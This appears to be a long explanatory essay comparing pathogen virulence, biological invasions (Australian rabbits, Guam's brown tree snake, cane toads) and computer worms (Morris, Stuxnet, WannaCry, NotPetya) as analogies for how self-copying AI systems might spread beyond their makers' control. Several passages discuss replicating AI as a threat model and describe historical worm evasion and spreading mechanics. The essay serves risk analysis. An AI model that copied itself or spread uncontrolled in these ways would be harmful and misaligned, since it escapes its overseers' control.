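Biologists long thought that such by-products would disappear. One reassuring pattern that Boudry takes from biology is that viruses often become less lethal. *Virulence Evolution in Host Populations with Heterogeneous Immune Responses* recounts that early writers thought this unavoidable, because a parasite that kills its host loses the resource it lives on. *Death is overrated* credits Roy Anderson and Robert May with overturning this view. They argued that selection favours whichever variant spreads best overall, which can be a harmful one.

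Their argument, the trade-off theory, starts from a fuller version of R0. *The adaptive evolution of virulence* (Cressler, McLeod and colleagues, 2015) gives the rate at which infections end as the sum of the recovery rate γ, the rate of death from other causes μ and the rate of death from the infection ν. R0 is then β/(γ + μ + ν). A variant that makes more copies of itself inside the host is likely to have a higher β, because the host sheds more of it, but also a higher ν.

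Suppose that infections end at a rate of 0.1 per day when the disease kills no one. A person with a harmless strain infects 0.15 people a day for an average of ten days, which gives an R0 of 1.5. A second strain infects 0.4 people a day but adds a death rate of 0.1 per day, so infections last five days on average and R0 is 2. A third infects 0.5 people a day with a death rate of 0.4, which shortens infections to two days and lowers R0 to 1. Selection favours the second strain, although it kills half its hosts. This result depends on the numbers, which are invented. *The virulence–transmission relationship in an obligate killer* explains that selection favours an intermediate level of virulence if each increase in virulence adds less transmission than the last, and the deadliest strain possible if each increase adds more.

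There is little direct evidence for the trade-off. Cressler and colleagues found that few experiments measure the quantities in the theory, such as the host's death rate over time. Comparisons between pathogens give some support. Pathogens that survive for a long time outside the body should lose less transmission when they kill their hosts, and one analysis of 16 human respiratory pathogens found that the more durable ones, such as smallpox, killed a larger share of patients. But a comparison of 16 viruses that infect the bacterium *E. coli* found the opposite.

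According to the theory, natural selection favors milder forms of a pathogen only if harming the host reduces the pathogen's spread. A program that copied itself between computers without disabling them, but harmed people, would face no such pressure to become milder.

### Myxoma virus in Australian rabbits

The best-known test of these ideas began as pest control in Australia, where settlers had introduced European rabbits. Myxoma virus, which mosquitoes carry between rabbits on their mouthparts, causes a harmless skin lump in a South American forest rabbit. In European rabbits it causes a disease called myxomatosis, and the strain researchers chose for release killed about 99.8% of those it infected.

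*Myxoma Virus and the Leporipoxviruses* (Kerr, Liu et al., 2015) describes how researchers infected wild rabbits at five sites in the Murray Valley in 1950. The virus spread poorly and seemed to have died out. It reappeared in December and crossed much of south-eastern Australia over the summer, helped by floods that let mosquitoes breed in normally dry country. Field workers could drive for days through land once full of rabbits and see only occasional survivors. They guessed that the virus had killed tens of millions.

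The virologist Frank Fenner and his colleagues then tracked how the virus changed. They collected samples from the field and gave a low dose of each to five or six laboratory rabbits. These rabbits were the same species as the wild ones but had no history of myxomatosis, so they provided a fixed standard. Fenner's group sorted the samples into five grades of virulence and later split the middle grade. *Divergent Evolutionary Pathways of Myxoma Virus in Australia* (Kerr, Cattadori and colleagues, 2022) gives the grades as follows.

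| Grade | Share of rabbits killed | Average survival |
|---|---|---|
| I | practically all | up to 13 days |
| II | 95% to 99% | 14 to 16 days |
| IIIA | 90% to 95% | 17 to 22 days |
| IIIB | 70% to 90% | 23 to 28 days |
| IV | 50% to 70% | 29 to 50 days |
| V | less than half | no figure, as most survive |

*Evolutionary History and Attenuation of Myxoma Virus on Two Continents* reports that within two years slightly weaker strains had become dominant, even though people kept releasing the original strain. From 1951 to 1980 most samples were grade III. The virus had become milder but was still extremely deadly by the standards of human disease.

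Mosquito experiments explain much of the change. The original strain killed rabbits in 10 to 12 days, which left little time for mosquitoes to pick it up. Grade V viruses also spread poorly, because the rabbit's immune system soon brought them under control. Grade IV viruses spread best, because the rabbits were slow both to die and to recover, and lived for weeks with large amounts of virus in their skin. *Virus shedding kinetics and unconventional virulence tradeoffs* notes that researchers first described the myxoma trade-off as one between virulence and recovery, and later as one between the rate and duration of transmission.

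Grade III dominated in the wild even though grade IV seemed to spread best, probably because the wild rabbits were becoming more resistant as the virus changed. At Lake Urana in New South Wales, researchers caught young rabbits that had not had the disease and infected them with the same moderately weakened strain each year. Over seven annual epidemics, the share that died fell from 90% to 26%. In a partly resistant rabbit, a grade III virus behaves much like a grade IV virus in a laboratory rabbit. A landowner's release of another strain in France in 1952 led to similar changes in Europe, so the Australian result is unlikely to have been due to chance.

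In the 1990s the virus seemed to become deadlier again. *Next step in the ongoing arms race* (2017) reports that most samples from that decade caused an immune collapse similar to septic shock in laboratory rabbits. Some killed faster than the strain from 1950. Wild rabbits of the same period did much better, and about half or fewer died. The virus had probably become more dangerous to rabbits without resistance as it adapted to resistant ones.

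Kerr and colleagues suggest that selection may have favoured viruses that suppress inflammation, because inflammation makes the skin scab over and mosquitoes then have trouble reaching the virus. In a rabbit without resistance, the same suppression lets bacteria invade the whole body. Antibacterial drugs delayed death from one of the newer viruses by more than four days but made no difference with the original, so a grade I virus from 2012 is not really equivalent to one from 1950. If they are right, the extra lethality in laboratory rabbits is a side effect of better transmission in wild ones. Nobody has yet found the mutations responsible.

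*Quantifying resistance to myxomatosis in wild rabbits produces novel evolutionary insights* (Cooke, Taggart and Patel, 2023) puts 37 Australian trials on a common scale. Resistance rose quickly for about ten years, levelled off for ten to fifteen, and rose sharply again after rabbit fleas, which people had introduced to help spread the virus, became established. Cooke and colleagues conclude that insects and food supply mattered too, and that the virus and rabbits alone cannot explain these steps. That seems right about the pace, which was less steady than the phrase "arms race" suggests. It is still compatible with the virus and rabbits having adapted to each other, which is all that many people mean by an arms race.

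### Whether a pathogen could wipe out its host

Kermack and McKendrick's threshold density is a reason to expect some hosts to survive. As hosts die, the rest meet less often, and R0 falls. McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, explain that in simple models the pathogen therefore disappears before the last host does. They also list conditions under which this protection fails. Other species may carry the pathogen without dying of it and keep infecting the vulnerable one. Transmission may not depend on crowding, as with sexually transmitted diseases, because animals look for mates even when few are left. And once a population is very small, chance events can wipe it out.

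The fungus *Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis* can keep spreading even when one of its host species becomes rare. It grows in the skin of frogs and other amphibians and upsets their balance of salts and water, which can stop the heart. Its swimming spores spread through streams and ponds, so animals can catch it without touching each other. Tadpoles carry it in their mouthparts and often survive, as do adults of hardier species in the same water, so the fungus can remain common in a stream while one of the frog species there goes extinct. It came from the Korean peninsula, and the trade in amphibians spread it around the world during the past century.

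McCallum and colleagues attribute more than 70 extinctions and about 500 endangered species to the amphibian chytrid fungus, more than to any other pathogen of vertebrates. *Differential recruitment drives pathogen‐mediated competition between species in an amphibian chytridiomycosis system* gives at least 90 presumed extinctions. The number is in dispute, partly because frogs also lose habitat and face other threats. *Endemic Infection of the Amphibian Chytrid Fungus in a Frog Community Post-Decline* describes extinctions or major declines in at least 14 frog species along mountain streams in Queensland. This is some of the clearer evidence, because the rainforest there was undisturbed and habitat loss can hardly be the cause. Some amphibian species elsewhere now show signs of recovery.

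Boudry is right that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts, but the exceptions include dozens of species lost to one fungus. McCallum and colleagues cite a survey that attributed only 31 of 833 animal and plant extinctions to infectious disease, but they think this figure is too low because an extinct species leaves little evidence of what killed it. Two native rats of Christmas Island disappeared within about a decade of the arrival of black rats in 1899. Researchers suspect a blood parasite only because museums happened to have specimens from before and after the arrival, and they found the parasite's DNA only in the later ones.

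The final-size equation predicts that very few people would escape a highly contagious disease. An R0 of 5 leaves 0.7% of the population uninfected, and an R0 of 15, roughly that of measles, leaves about three people in ten million. People are better protected by the fact that they do not mix at random. Some live on remote islands, and others would isolate themselves as soon as they heard the news. Infection also rarely means certain death. Even a disease that infected everyone and had the same fatality rate as the original myxoma strain would leave about 16 million people alive.

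Those survivors could not count on recovering as the rabbits did. The rabbits at Lake Urana went through about seven generations in seven years, which would take people nearly two centuries. A human population that had shrunk that far would also face hunger and the loss of medicine and trade, which the equations leave out. The trade-off theory describes how selection changes a pathogen in the long run, so it is little help in predicting how lethal the pathogen will be on arrival. Myxoma virus killed almost every rabbit it infected when people first released it, because the proteins that let it persist in its original host overwhelmed the new host's immune system. A pathogen that came from an animal or a laboratory could likewise kill a great many people before selection could make it milder.

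## Biological invasions

The rabbits that myxoma virus killed in Australia were descended from animals that a settler imported from England in 1859 and released. Within about fifty years, rabbits had spread across most of the continent. Introduced plants and animals multiply as viruses do, but most of them harm native species by eating them, poisoning them or using up the resources they need, rather than by infecting them. The effects can continue long after the introduced species has become rare.

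### The stages of an invasion

*A proposed unified framework for biological invasions* (Blackburn, Pyšek and colleagues, 2011) divides an invasion into four stages. In transport, people carry a species beyond its native range. In introduction, the species enters the new environment through release, escape or accident. In establishment, it forms a population that sustains itself over several generations. In spread, that population reaches new places.

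Each stage of an invasion has its own barriers. Fences and greenhouses contain many zoo animals and house plants, but insects and fungi often bypass this barrier because people bring them in unknowingly. An introduced species must then survive and reproduce, and its population can still fail if deaths outnumber births in the long run. A spreading population has to establish itself again in each new place, under conditions increasingly different from those where it started.

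A species can establish itself after earlier introductions have failed, as starlings did in New York and pines did in the South African shrubland called fynbos. Some species spread widely and then collapse.

Many accounts add harm as a fifth stage. Blackburn and colleagues leave it out because harm can occur at any stage. A single fox that reached Garden Island in Western Australia had an impact without founding a population. Other species spread widely and seem harmless, although in most such cases the evidence may be missing. The extent of an invasion is therefore a poor measure of its harm.

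### What helps a species to establish itself

A species is much more likely to establish itself when more individuals arrive and when they arrive more often. If each animal has a 5% chance of founding a lasting line of descendants, regardless of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is 23% for five animals and 92% for fifty.

In reality the animals' chances often depend on one another. In a small population, animals may not find mates, plants may not attract pollinators, and inbreeding may weaken the offspring. The Allee effect is the lower growth per individual that results. In its strong form, populations below a critical size die out, as in this equation for a population of size n:

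dn/dt = rn(n/A − 1)(1 − n/K)

Here r sets the pace of growth, K is the largest population the place can support, and A is the critical size. If A is 50 and K is 1,000, a population of 40 shrinks and a population of 60 grows. A hundred animals arriving together would therefore establish themselves, but ten shipments of ten would all fail if each arrived after the last had died out. The simple epidemic model has no critical size, but some modellers have applied one to populations of self-copying AI systems.

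Du, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Invasion dynamics of super invaders* that 744 of 1,466 recorded bird introductions failed. This fits models with an Allee effect, in which small populations die out, but it is weak evidence for the effect because an unsuitable climate or bad luck would also produce failures. They also discuss the muskrat, which invaded much of Europe from five animals. In their own model, animals at the edge of the range advance or retreat to keep their density at a preferred level. If that level is high enough, the population spreads however small it was at the start. This mathematical result doesn't establish why the muskrats spread, since the first five may just have been lucky.

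Introduced species may also do well because they have left their predators and parasites behind, which biologists call enemy release. Or they may have a trait, such as a poison, that native species have never encountered and cannot resist. Jeschke, Gómez Aparicio and colleagues (2012), in *Support for major hypotheses in invasion biology is uneven and declining*, reviewed 371 published tests of six hypotheses. Both ideas had more support than the idea that ecosystems with many species resist invaders. But support for the six hypotheses fell over time, so early results probably made them look stronger than they are.

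Enemy release might also let plants evolve to put fewer resources into defence and more into growth. A chapter in *Invasion Biology* (Jeschke and Heger, 2018) finds that this can only rarely explain a successful invasion. The absence of enemies can help a plant as soon as it arrives, before it has evolved.

### The tens rule

In the 1980s and 1990s the ecologist Mark Williamson proposed that about one species in ten passes each step of an invasion. Of 1,000 species that people transport, about 100 would get into the wild, ten would establish themselves and one would become a pest. Williamson allowed a range of 5% to 20% at each step. The rule became popular, but according to Jeschke and Heger's book it was based only on the idea that most species fail, not on a model.

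Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, compared it with 102 tests from 65 publications and found no support for it.

| Step | Tens rule | Average in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced species that establish themselves | 10% | over 40% |
| Established species that spread | 10% | over 30% |
| Established species that do significant harm | 10% | about 25% |
| Introduced species that do significant harm | 1% | about 16% |

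On average, about half of vertebrates and a quarter of plants and invertebrates passed each step of the invasion process. These averages come from different sets of studies, so multiplying them gives only an approximate overall rate. Jeschke and Strayer (2005), in *Invasion success of vertebrates in Europe and North America*, had already found a rate of about 50% for vertebrates that people moved between the two continents.

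These rates are probably too high, because failed introductions often go unrecorded. Counts of established plants avoid part of this problem. *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems* (Pfadenhauer and Bradley, 2024) used data on 9,501 established and 2,924 invasive plants. A summary of the study, NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024), gives average invasion rates of 17% to 25%, ranging from as low as 7.2% on some mainlands to as high as 33% on tropical islands. Rates vary so much by location that no single percentage can reliably predict the outcome of the next introduction.

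### How fast an invasion spreads

Suppose a population grows at a rate r while its members wander at random. The diffusion coefficient D measures the wandering, so that after t years the average squared distance from the starting point is 4Dt. If N₀ animals start at one point, the density at a distance x is:

n = (N₀/4πDt) × e^(rt − x²/4Dt)

In the exponent, rt is the effect of growth and x²/4Dt is the effect of distance. The edge of the range lies roughly where the two cancel out, which gives x = 2√(rD) × t. The edge therefore moves at a steady speed:

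v = 2√(rD)

The statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher found this speed in 1937, and Skellam (1951) applied it to the spread of animals and plants. With r = 1 per year and D = 10 square kilometres per year, v is about 6.3 kilometres a year, or 632 kilometres in a century. Without population growth, a typical line of descendants would wander only about 63 kilometres in that time. Because v is proportional to the square root of r, a species has to breed four times as fast to spread twice as fast.

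Skellam tested the idea on muskrats, North American rodents that people had brought to an estate near Prague. Du and colleagues say that five escaped from a farm in 1905, while van den Bosch says that a Czech prince brought five back from a hunting trip in Alaska and released them. Skellam measured the area of their range on a map for successive years and found that its square root rose in a straight line. *Malthusian growth and dispersal in an infinite habitat* explains that if the range is roughly a circle, dividing the slope of that line by √π gives the speed at which its edge advances.

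The straight line shows that the speed was steady, but testing whether the formula gives the right speed requires estimates of r and D from other evidence. Sharov (1995), in *Diffusion Models*, gives r as 0.2 to 1.1 per year and D as 51 to 230 square kilometres per year, so the formula predicts speeds of 6.4 to 31.8 kilometres a year. The observed speeds were 0.9 to 25.4 kilometres a year. Sharov considers this a good match, which is fair for the faster fronts, but the slowest moved at about a seventh of the lowest predicted speed.

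Long jumps are a bigger problem for the formula. Kot, Lewis and van den Driessche (1996), in *Dispersal data and the spread of invading organisms*, point out that models often assume that dispersal distances are normally distributed, but real plants and animals make more very long moves than a normal distribution predicts. A few such moves can found new populations far ahead of the front, and the invasion may then keep accelerating. Speeds also vary within a species. Haubrock, Tarkan and colleagues (2025), in *The spread of non-native species*, report that house sparrows spread by 17 kilometres a year in the United States, 28 in Europe and from 6 to over 100 in Australia.

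### Rabbits in Australia

The first British fleet brought rabbits to Australia in 1788, and many other ships brought more, but for seventy years none overran the mainland. At the end of 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner in Victoria, received 24 rabbits from England and used them to stock his estate for hunting. Alves and colleagues (2022), in *A single introduction of wild rabbits triggered the biological invasion of Australia*, compared the genes of rabbits from across the country and traced the invasion to this shipment. They think the invasion succeeded because Austin's rabbits had wild ancestors, while earlier arrivals were mostly tame breeds.

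In 1858, anyone could have cited dozens of failed introductions as evidence that rabbits would never overrun Australia. A pathogen can fail to spread several times by chance, but the rabbits that later spread also differed from the earlier ones. Similarly, the failure of early versions of an AI system to spread is weak evidence that a later version with new abilities will also fail.

Austin's rabbits spread at up to about 100 kilometres a year. In 1901, Western Australia began building a fence about 1,800 kilometres long to keep them out, but rabbits had already crossed its line before workers finished it. Popular accounts put the population at 10 billion by the 1920s, but that figure is almost certainly a guess.

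Rabbits do much of their damage by eating seedlings. In dry country, less than one rabbit per hectare is enough to stop some native trees and shrubs from replacing themselves. The land still looks wooded for decades, until the old trees die. Myxoma virus was only a partial remedy because an epidemic that kills nine rabbits in ten can leave enough to eat the seedlings.

### The brown tree snake on Guam

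The brown tree snake probably reached Guam, an island in the western Pacific, in military cargo soon after the Second World War. Guam's only other snake was a small burrowing species, and its birds had no defence against a predator that climbs trees at night. Ten of Guam's twelve native forest bird species disappeared from the island.

Biologists at first suspected that pesticides or disease had killed Guam's forest birds. *Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Julie Savidge, 1987) showed that the birds had vanished from one part of the island after another as the brown tree snake spread. By then the snake had been on Guam for about forty years.

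The snake could destroy its bird prey without starving because it also eats small lizards, which breed quickly and remained common. In some places there were probably 50 to 100 snakes per hectare, and they could go on eating birds however rare the birds became. Without other prey, a predator should starve once it destroys its food supply, much as a pathogen should die out when it runs short of hosts. The amphibian chytrid fungus avoids dying out by persisting in frog species that survive it.

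The loss of the birds then changed the forest. Haldre Rogers and colleagues counted up to 40 times as many spiders on Guam in the wet season as on nearby islands that still had birds. They also estimated that the loss of seed-carrying birds had reduced the number of new seedlings of two common trees by 61% to 92%, though the snake eats neither seeds nor seedlings. The snake has also been expensive for people, causing more than 1,600 power cuts between 1978 and 1997 by climbing on electrical equipment.

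Guam's snakes and Australia's rabbits show that a newcomer can take over without being smarter or better organised if its surroundings have no defence against it. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* lists both among its examples of what happens when a smarter and better organised agent enters a domain. They are poor examples of that, because the snakes are not obviously smarter than birds and were not organised, but they do give a different reason to worry about AI.

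### The cane toad

In 1935 Queensland's sugar industry imported cane toads from Hawaii to eat the beetles that were damaging its crop. According to Du and colleagues, there is no evidence that they affected the number of beetles, but the toads became a serious pest themselves. Australia has no native toads, so many of its predators have no resistance to toad poison and die when they bite a toad. Populations of the northern quoll, a cat-sized marsupial, collapsed in parts of the north soon after toads arrived.

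The toad invasion front advanced by about 10 kilometres a year in the first decades and now advances by 40 to 50. *Invasion and the evolution of speed in toads* (Phillips and colleagues, 2006) reports that the first toads to reach a site near Darwin had longer legs than those that came later, and that toads with longer legs moved further. The fastest toads end up together at the front because they are fast. They breed with one another there, and some of their offspring are faster still. This differs from ordinary selection because it can happen even if fast toads leave no more offspring than slow ones, but like ordinary selection it involves no foresight.

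In the formula, if r stayed the same, D would have to increase 25-fold to produce a fivefold rise in speed. The warm, wet north may suit toads better, which would account for part of the change. But when Phillips and colleagues later raised the young of toads from different regions under the same conditions, those with parents from the front still moved further. The speed also harms the toads, since about one in ten large adults near the front has arthritis of the spine.

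### The global toll

In 2023 IPBES, an intergovernmental body that reviews research on biodiversity, published a global assessment of invasive species. It reported that people have established more than 37,000 species outside their native ranges, with about 200 more each year. More than 3,500 of these species have documented harmful effects. Invasive species contributed to 60% of recorded global extinctions of plants and animals, and were the only cause of 16%. IPBES estimated that they cost more than $423 billion in 2019 and that this cost had at least quadrupled every decade since 1970.

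About 9% of the 37,000 species are known to be harmful. This share is consistent with the tens rule but is weak evidence for it, because it includes only documented harm and most of the species have not been studied closely. Reported costs have also risen partly because there has been more research.

*Using species ranges and macroeconomic data to fill the gap in costs of biological invasions* (Soto et al., 2025) estimates costs in countries where a species lives but nobody has recorded what it costs. The modelled total was about $2.2 trillion from 1960 to 2022, many times what earlier records showed. That averages about $35 billion a year, far below the IPBES figure for 2019. Costs have risen and the two estimates cover different species and kinds of cost, so this estimate doesn't simply replace the IPBES one. Each gives a rough order of magnitude at best.

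### Late warnings and lasting damage

Haubrock and colleagues describe the usual course of an invasion as a slow start, a rapid expansion and a levelling off as suitable places fill up. The people who introduced a species can die before the slow start ends. Ingo Kowarik studied trees and shrubs introduced to the Brandenburg region of Germany and found an average of 147 years between a species' first introduction and the start of its spread.

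During some of these delays, the population is doubling steadily but is still small, a stage that can last for decades in a slow-growing plant. Other species start to spread faster when a pollinator arrives, the climate warms or a new shipment brings better-adapted plants. Early records rarely show which is happening. An epidemic can also start unnoticed, but people fall ill within days or weeks, whereas a tree may take decades to produce its first seeds.

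Removing an invasive species does not always undo the damage. Killing every invasive snake on Guam would not bring back the extinct Guam flycatcher, and many trees would still lack birds to carry their seeds. The Guam kingfisher survived only because zoos took in some of the last birds and bred them. But plants on Macquarie Island, between Australia and Antarctica, began to recover soon after a campaign killed the last rabbits there in the early 2010s. Recovery seems to depend mainly on whether the native species survive somewhere and whether people can remove the invader completely, which is far easier on a small island than on a continent.

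### Whether being alien is what matters

Some ecologists think the line between native and alien species is drawn in the wrong place. Hoffmann and Courchamp (2016) argue that species that colonise new places naturally go through the same stages and meet the same barriers as those that people introduce. They consider the two processes scientifically identical, and say human transport only lets more individuals and species arrive. Other critics add that native species can also become pests, and that many introduced species, including most food crops, are harmless or useful.

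The debate about non-native species has become bitter. Pereyra and colleagues claim that invasion biology is biased against these species and that there is a concerted effort to stifle other views. In response, Simberloff (2024) notes that people have made similar accusations against climate research. That comparison doesn't settle whether invasion biology is biased, and a researcher who expects harm from a non-native species is more likely to look for it.

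Some evidence suggests that origin matters. Simberloff, Souza and colleagues (2012), in *The natives are restless, but not often and mostly when disturbed*, found that experts in the United States were about 40 times as likely to class a plant as invasive if it was non-native. The ratio is based on expert judgement, so it could include the bias that critics complain of, but that bias would have to be enormous to explain all of it.

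Hoffmann and Courchamp seem right that the way a species arrives does not in itself make it harmful. A snake that had drifted to Guam on a log would have found the same defenceless birds. The birds were vulnerable because they had no history with such a predator, and "alien" is a rough label for that lack. The label has no obvious meaning for an AI system, which people build in the society where they use it, but a society can still lack experience of what a new system does.

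## Computer worms that went further than their makers meant

Several of the best-known computer worms had effects that their makers probably did not want, even though a worm's programmer writes every instruction in it. The programmer ought to be much better at predicting what a worm will do than the people who brought rabbits and cane toads to Australia were at predicting the effects of animals they did not design. AI systems are somewhere between worms and animals, because people build them but do not write their behaviour line by line.

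### The Morris worm

Robert Tappan Morris meant the worm he released on 2 November 1988 to spread widely without anyone noticing. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, the worm was meant to demonstrate how poor computer network security was. It was supposed to use little computing time and leave normal work undisturbed.

The evidence about Morris's motive is thin. He refused to talk to the panel that investigated the worm for Cornell, his university. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Cornell Report Reviews Morris Computer Virus*, the panel thought he might have had no explicit purpose. The Computer History Museum's *Robert T. Morris* reports that he apologised in 2008 and said he had wanted to estimate the size of the internet. But PC Gamer's *Remembering the Morris Worm, the first internet felony* reports finding no public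 statement by him since the trial, so the 2008 remark is doubtful.

The code is better evidence that he wanted the worm to go unnoticed. Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, describe how the worm ran under the name of a common program and replaced itself with a fresh copy about every three minutes, so that no process ran for long. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, found no code meant to damage computers, but also none that would stop the worm from spreading.

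A worm meant to stay hidden should run only one copy on each computer, because extra copies slow the machine down. Morris made new copies check whether another was already running. He worried that defenders would keep the worm out by setting up their computers to answer "yes" falsely, so he had it ignore the answer one time in seven. The court describes this as duplicating on every seventh "yes". Those who took the code apart found a slightly different rule, in which one new copy in seven never checked at all. Spafford calls these copies "immortal".

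Morris's worm ignored one in seven answers saying that a computer was already infected, so an infected computer never became fully immune. Unlike an ordinary epidemic, the worm could keep multiplying after it had reached every vulnerable machine.

Suppose each copy breaks into one computer an hour and runs for ten days, until someone restarts the machine. The hourly rate is invented, but the court says that restarts typically happened every week or two. Each copy then makes 240 break-ins. If every vulnerable computer is already infected and one new copy in seven stays, each permanent copy adds about 34 more, and their number doubles roughly every five hours. If only one in a thousand stayed, each would add about 0.24, and the surplus copies would die out because that is below 1, the same threshold as for R0.

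The real worm was less regular than this. Each copy skipped machines it had already infected, though it cleared its list after twelve hours, and overloaded computers made fewer attacks. Even so, one machine at the University of Chicago logged more than 225 attempts from Cornell in a single night. At the University of Utah, the average number of programs waiting to run rose to 100 within an hour of infection. The normal figure for such a machine outside working hours was below 10.

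The ratio was one of several mistakes. Eichin and Rochlis found that the check often failed when several copies arrived within a few seconds of one another. All of them looked for an established copy and found none. One then began answering later checks, and the others kept running but could no longer be detected by a check. The check could also time out on a slow computer, so overloading made further overloading more likely. Even a copy that was due to quit spent time collecting targets and guessing passwords before it did.

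Spafford thinks the immortal copies were probably the main cause of the overload, while Eichin and Rochlis blame the faulty check more. If they are right, a better ratio would have delayed the overload but not prevented it. In either case, the worm's speed defeated its purpose, because people noticed it when their computers slowed down.

Morris realised what was happening within hours and contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning with instructions for stopping the worm. The warning took more than a day to reach many of the people who needed it. The Second Circuit attributed the delay to a clogged network, and Eichin and Rochlis attributed it more specifically to a relay computer that was offline for most of the crisis. Many sites had shut down their mail because the worm was using mail programs to spread, and this also cut them off from advice on how to stop it.

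The usual figure of 6,000 infected computers, which Azhar gives, has a weak basis. On the evening after the release, two MIT officials told a television crew that the internet had about 60,000 computers and that the worm had infected perhaps 10% of the 2,000 at MIT. Eichin and Rochlis, who also worked at MIT, call the 10% "a pure guess". Reporters applied it to the whole internet and got 6,000.

Hoy, Brewer and colleagues (1989), in *Computer Security*, a report for the US Congress, note that the proportion of machines vulnerable to the Morris worm at other sites differed from MIT's. They cite a Harvard researcher who surveyed users over the internet and estimated that 1,000 to 3,000 machines were infected. Spafford puts the share at less than 5%, or fewer than 3,000 computers, while Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, puts it at one in 20 or more. Someone at Stanford wrote at the time that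 the worm had reached most of the Unix machines on campus, and mentioned about 2,500 of them. If all of those were infected, the lower estimates are too low, but the message is too short to be sure. The evidence supports only a rough figure of a few thousand. Estimates of the cost vary even more, from $100,000 to $10 million.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet's makers also wanted their worm to reach many computers unnoticed, but they meant it to destroy equipment in a single place, the uranium enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran, where thousands of centrifuges spin uranium gas at high speed. A Belarusian antivirus company discovered the worm in June 2010 while looking into a customer's faulty computers in Iran.

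Stuxnet is only partly a worm in the strict sense, because it copied itself across local networks without help but needed people to carry it from one network to another. The control systems at Natanz had no connection to the internet, so people had to bring it in on USB sticks or laptops.

In *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), Nicolas Falliere, Liam O Murchu and Eric Chien of the security company Symantec distinguish the code that spread the Stuxnet worm from its payloads, the parts that do the damage. The spreading code ran on ordinary Windows computers almost anywhere. The payload they analysed most fully acted only when it found a particular model of Siemens industrial controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters, which set the speed of motors. The converters had to come from either of two manufacturers, one Finnish and one Iranian, and be running at between 807 and 1,210 hertz.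 Very few factories have such a set-up.

When everything matched, the payload did nothing to the motors for about two weeks or longer. It then raised their frequency from the normal 1,064 hertz or so to 1,410 hertz for 15 minutes. About four weeks later it slowed them almost to a stop for 50 minutes, and later it repeated the cycle.

Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, described an older payload of the worm in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013). It closed valves to build up pressure inside the centrifuges while replaying 21 seconds of normal readings to the operators. Langner thinks the makers wanted to wear the centrifuges out gradually, because destroying them all at once would have given the sabotage away. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated from inspectors' records that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000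 centrifuges.

The makers also put limits on the spread. The worm deleted itself from a USB stick after the stick had infected three computers, and it was set to stop spreading altogether on 24 June 2012. But one computer could infect any number of sticks, and the limit of three didn't apply to spread across a local network. Each infected computer could therefore still infect more than one other on average, which is enough for an epidemic to grow.

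By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 computers infected with Stuxnet, some 60% of them in Iran. Most of the others were in countries such as Indonesia and India. The oil company Chevron later said it had found the worm on its network and had suffered no harm. There are no well-documented cases of the payload damaging machinery outside Natanz, so the checks on the payload seem to have worked even though the worm spread far beyond its target.

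Stuxnet's spread may not have surprised its makers. The journalist David Sanger, citing unnamed officials, reported in 2012 that a programming error had let the worm leave Natanz on an engineer's computer. Ralph Langner doubts this account because the worm sent details of the computers it infected back to its makers' servers. He argues that they must have expected it to reach outsiders and wanted to follow its progress.

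Symantec's evidence supports Langner. The worm kept a record of the computers it had passed through, which let Symantec trace 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Kaspersky, another security company, later identified the five as industrial firms that could apparently give the worm a route into the plant. If the worm started at such firms, it had infected computers outside Natanz before it got in. The makers probably accepted infections elsewhere in order to reach the target, but had hoped to avoid discovery.

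Sanger's sources said that the United States and Israel built Stuxnet together, though neither government has officially confirmed it. The worm used four Windows flaws unknown to Microsoft, and its makers knew the plant's layout in detail, so they clearly had a lot of money and good intelligence. That doesn't identify them, but most specialists accept Sanger's account of who they were, and it is probably right.

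### WannaCry and NotPetya

The two most damaging worms of 2017 both used an exploit that their makers had not written. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed the exploit, later known as EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows to run code on another computer without any action by its user. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it.

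WannaCry appeared four weeks after the leak. It encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom, and within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the organisations that run public hospitals and related services, which cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. There is no sign that anyone targeted them. The worm tried internet addresses more or less at random, and many health organisations had unpatched computers.

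A check in WannaCry's own code stopped the worm. Before doing anything else, each copy tried to contact a long, meaningless web address, and it shut down if it got a reply. The British researcher Marcus Hutchins noticed that nobody owned the address and registered it to track the infections, and new copies began to shut down. The check may have been a clumsy attempt to avoid study, since analysts often run malicious programs on isolated systems that answer every request. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, call the check an accidental kill switch and say that it halted the attack after seven hours.

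The switch did not recover encrypted files, and it did not work on networks that couldn't reach the address. Versions of the worm without a working switch also appeared, and one of them stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC more than a year later.

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage. Its makers received only about $140,000 in ransoms, or roughly $1 for every $7,000 of damage. Victims had little reason to pay, because the makers had made it hard to tell who had paid. The United States and Britain blame North Korea, which denies responsibility. Some researchers suspect that the worm got loose before it was finished, which would explain both the kill switch and the poor payment system.

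NotPetya followed in late June. Its makers hid it in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many businesses in Ukraine used for their taxes. It spread mainly within the networks it had entered, using EternalBlue and passwords found in computers' memory, whereas WannaCry had searched the whole internet for victims. A computer with Microsoft's patch could still be infected if an unpatched machine on the same network held an administrator's password. NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but paying was useless because the makers had no way to restore the files.

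The United States and Britain attribute NotPetya to Russian military intelligence, and Russia denies it. Halstead and Righetti say its makers designed it to keep the damage within Ukraine. Its entry point fits that account, but many foreign companies had offices in Ukraine, and the worm spread abroad through their internal networks. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers. The worm reached the drug company Merck and even the Russian state oil company Rosneft.

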